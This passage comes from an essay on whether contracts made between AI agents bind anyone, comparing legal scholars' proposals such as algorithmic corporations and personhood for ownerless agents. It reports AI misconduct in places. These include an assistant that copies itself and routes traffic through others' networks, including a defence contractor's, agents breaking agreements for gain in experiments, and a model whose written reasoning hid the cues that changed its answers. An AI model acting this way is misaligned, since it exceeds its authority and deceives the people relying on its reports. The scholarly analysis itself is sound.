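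Hoffman gives three reasons for holding companies to the deals their programs make. A supplier may have relied on the deal and shipped the widgets. It would be expensive for courts to look for a real agreement behind every automated sale. And if companies could escape liability by blaming their programs, they would let them make risky deals and then disown the bad ones. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its customer-service chatbot promised a refund that the airline's published policy ruled out. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

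These reasons all concern people, or organisations that people run. Hoffman answers Toomey by finding people to whom the usual reasons for enforcement apply, rather than reasons that apply to programs. So the case for enforcement rests mostly on its effects, even though the agreement determines what each side has to do.

Toomey can accept the simplest cases in which AI agents have principals. Two people can agree in advance to abide by whatever a model produces, and a court then enforces their agreement, not the model's. But Hoffman doubts that most automated sales fit this pattern. He imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that makes the company cover some of the suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff, who have never seen the clause, accept the goods and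 pay the invoices.

The company authorised the agent, but it may not have agreed to the clause. If it had used a human buyer, at least one person on its side could have understood the clause before accepting it. The law treats a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal as having adopted the whole deal, but it is hard to say what counts as "knowingly" when a company has avoided finding out. On the agreement-based account, the company's duty would have to come from its decision to let the agent buy on its behalf. That works well when the agent does what the company set it up to do, as someone who gives a friend a signed blank cheque can hardly complain about the amount, but less well when the agent makes an error. On the effects-based account, suppliers have a good case for enforcing the clause if they charged less because they were counting on it, and a weak case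 if they never took it into account.

### Attributing everything to the principals

Gervais and Nay would say that a contract between programs has everything it needs. In *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that lawyers use the concept of intent to decide who is responsible, not to report what went on in someone's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they convict companies of crimes although companies have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose acts count as those of their principals, and they locate the intent in the decision to use a system for making deals.

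They accept that the system may do things its principal didn't have in mind. In one experiment, they tested whether AI agents would keep pursuing a goal through a series of failures, and in another, whether agents would invent negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. They say the results help us understand the gap between what people first tell a system to do and how it ends up behaving. They think this gap is a reason to be clear about who is responsible, rather than to make the system a legal person.

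*Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes registering each AI agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

On this approach, whoever deployed the seller's model owes the widgets to whoever deployed the buyer's. If both are human traders, this is an ordinary duty between people. If they are Alder and Birch, we still have to ask what one company can owe another. Gervais and Nay want to trace responsibility to "identifiable human principals", but they also point out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company deployed the seller's model, we might be able to trace responsibility only to another program.

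Gervais and Nay explain legal duties and explicitly avoid giving AI systems any moral standing, which fits the legal-only account. But they defend the law partly because it protects people's reasonable expectations, which is a reason based on the law's effects.

### What did the programs agree to?

Even when it is clear who has to perform, it may not be clear what they owe. Suppose Alder's and Birch's programs agree overnight that Alder will supply "1,000 units" for $50,000, and Alder's catalogue counts a box of ten parts as one unit. The agreement could mean that Alder owes 1,000 parts or 10,000.

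A court could ask human negotiators what they had understood. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, doubts that questioning the programs would help. Good records can show what instructions the programs had and what they committed to, but not reliably why. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted cues that changed the answers of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its written reasoning mentioned the cues only about a quarter of the time. If a lawyer asks a program what it meant by "units", it will compose an answer on the spot, and perhaps a different one the next day.

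*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual tools for interpreting contracts all assume a human principal with a state of mind. For example, courts ask what the parties intended, or what they would have agreed to if they had thought about the problem. Everyone at Alder and Birch was asleep, so a court would have no such state of mind to interpret.

This is a particular problem for the agreement-based account. If Alder owes whatever the programs agreed on, and nothing determines whether they agreed on parts or boxes, then nothing determines what Alder owes. A court can still choose a reading based on trade customs or the companies' past dealings, though Hoffman notes that two programs making their first deal may have no such history. Under the effects-based account, the court can also consider what people could sensibly have planned for. Each part costs Alder about $40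 to make, so nobody at Birch could have been counting on 10,000 of them for $50,000.

### Making the AI system the party

Attribution is useful only if there is a principal to find. It would matter less if AI agents kept their agreements anyway, but experiments so far aren't encouraging. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents based on language models gained by breaking agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes promises between self-interested AI agents as "cheap talk" without outside enforcement. Someone can start or stop such an agent at any time, so it may not have a lasting reputation to protect. Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements would be weak here, because it is hard to recognise a newly started agent as a conditional cooperator.

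Some writers therefore want the law to be able to hold the AI system itself to its contracts. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, Linarelli (2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities roughly as broad as a human's, could be a party to a contract in its own right rather than on someone else's behalf.

Linarelli compares the objective theory of contract to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A machine passes the test if someone who questions it by text can't reliably tell it from a human. Under the objective theory, courts also use outward behaviour to decide what someone agreed to. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that even if twenty bishops proved that a man had meant something unusual by his words, a court would generally hold him to their usual meaning.

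Linarelli argues that the objective theory determines whether a contract exists, not just how to prove it. He supports this with the American rules on mental illness. Someone who was too ill to understand a fair contract may be unable to cancel it once both sides have carried it out, if the other side didn't know about the illness. So a contract can stand even if one party never understood it. But Toomey could answer that this rule protects people who dealt with the ill person in good faith. If both parties are models without principals, there is nobody for the rule to protect.

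Linarelli recognises that contract law alone can't settle who may be a party to a contract, so he turns to Scanlon's contractualism and asks whether people could reasonably reject a principle that lets AI systems make contracts. He thinks they could, unless the systems were compatible with the way humans trade. A system would have to consider the other side's interests as well as its own, understand ownership, notice cheating and respond to trust and reputation, or at least simulate these abilities. If it met this standard and the law recognised it, the system itself would owe the goods it had agreed to supply and could demand payment in its own name.

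An agreement between AI agents would set the content of their legal duties, but the reason for recognising those duties would depend mainly on what people could reasonably reject. That test seems almost too easy to pass when two systems that act on no one's behalf deal only with each other. If they trade widgets that nobody wants, people have little reason to object to the deal, but also no reason to enforce it.

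### A company run by programs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* proposes placing AI programs inside a legal entity. It begins with a story about someone who lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible or even how many took part. Contracts raise the same difficulty, because if one copy promises to deliver goods and then disappears, it is unclear which copy owes them.

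Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It has identifiable human owners, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Programs act for it by presenting a secure digital certificate, and those in charge can give other programs narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. In law, anything a program does with the A-corp's credentials is the A-corp's act and nobody else's. So if two A-corps agree to a sale of the widgets, the seller owes them to the buyer, whichever copies negotiated the deal.

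The owners would normally risk only the money they had invested. If the seller's breach costs the buyer $5,000 and the seller has assets of $2,000, the buyer will usually recover no more than $2,000. If a person had deployed the selling program directly, Gervais and Nay's approach would make that person responsible for the full $5,000. Arbel and colleagues accept this limit partly because it gives people a reason to use A-corps and partly because punishing owners for harm they couldn't have prevented has no deterrent effect.

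A court can influence what AI agents do even if the programs feel nothing, because an agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal and the court can threaten to take them away. Arbel and colleagues treat whether AI systems deserve moral consideration as a separate question. Like Gervais and Nay, they describe legal duties that exist to prevent harm to people. As with Gauthier's argument, the threat of losing money gives an A-corp a reason to deliver the widgets but no moral duty to the buyer.

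The shell also changes who can cancel a duty. Whichever program holds the buyer's master key can settle the buyer's lawsuits on any terms, so it could release the seller even if the buyer's human owner would rather have the widgets. That release would be legally valid, but on the effects-based account it is less clear that it should count morally. Birch's board could release Alder because it was changing a plan that people at Birch had a stake in, whereas a program may be changing the plan to suit a goal that none of the owners share.

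### Agents that have lost their owners

An A-corp always has an owner, but Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, are more concerned with AI agents that don't. A program that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep trading for years after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor wouldn't solve this, because sponsors can die or hide behind anonymous companies. Leibo and colleagues compare such a program to a ship that has caused damage while its owner is out of reach. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

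Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle, and they would give each kind of agent whichever rights and responsibilities are useful. If a program has an owner, the money to pay damages could come from a fund like the *peculium* in Roman law. A slave owner set this money aside for a slave to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to its value. If the program has no owner, a court could seize its money or cancel its registration. Registrations would have to be hard to replace, or the program could copy itself and carry on under a new name.

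The ship helps to explain how an ownerless program could owe something, but not how anyone could owe something to it. When one ship damages another, the court sells the first ship to compensate people, not the other ship. The best reason for giving an ownerless program claims of its own is also to protect people, because it can't pay the people it owes if nobody has to pay it. Kolt describes an AI agent that buys data for market research and goes to court, or at least demands a refund, if the data never arrives. An ownerless agent might need to do the same.

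Leibo and colleagues largely reject the contrast between legal and moral persons, so their view doesn't fit neatly into any of the three accounts. They think a community confers both kinds of status, and that people call a norm moral to insist that it is exceptionally important and applies very widely. If a community felt strongly enough about contracts between programs, one program could owe another the widgets morally as well as legally. The duty would come from the community's decision, as on the legal-only account, but the community would decide this way because it was useful, presumably to people.

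The idea that a community's decision settles moral status is hard to accept for human beings after *Dred Scott*, but easier for programs without interests, since there may be nothing about them for the community to get wrong.

The table shows what each proposal implies about the sale of the widgets.

| Proposal | If the models have principals | If they have none | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
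| Toomey | The principals owe each other what they really agreed to | Nobody owes anything | None, because only agreements between minds deserve enforcement |
| Gervais and Nay | The seller's principal owes the widgets to the buyer's principal | There is nobody to hold responsible | Legal-only, with effects on people as the reason for the law |
| Linarelli | The principals owe each other, as now | One AI system owes the other, if both are capable enough and the law recognises them | Legal-only, with a test of what people could reasonably reject |
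| Arbel and colleagues | One A-corp owes the other, and the owners risk their investment | The models have no legal identity outside an A-corp | Legal-only, with effects on people as the reason for the law |
| Leibo and colleagues | The owner is responsible, perhaps only up to the value of a fund | A registered model owes the widgets itself, if that arrangement is useful | Mostly effects-based, with no firm line between legal and moral duties |
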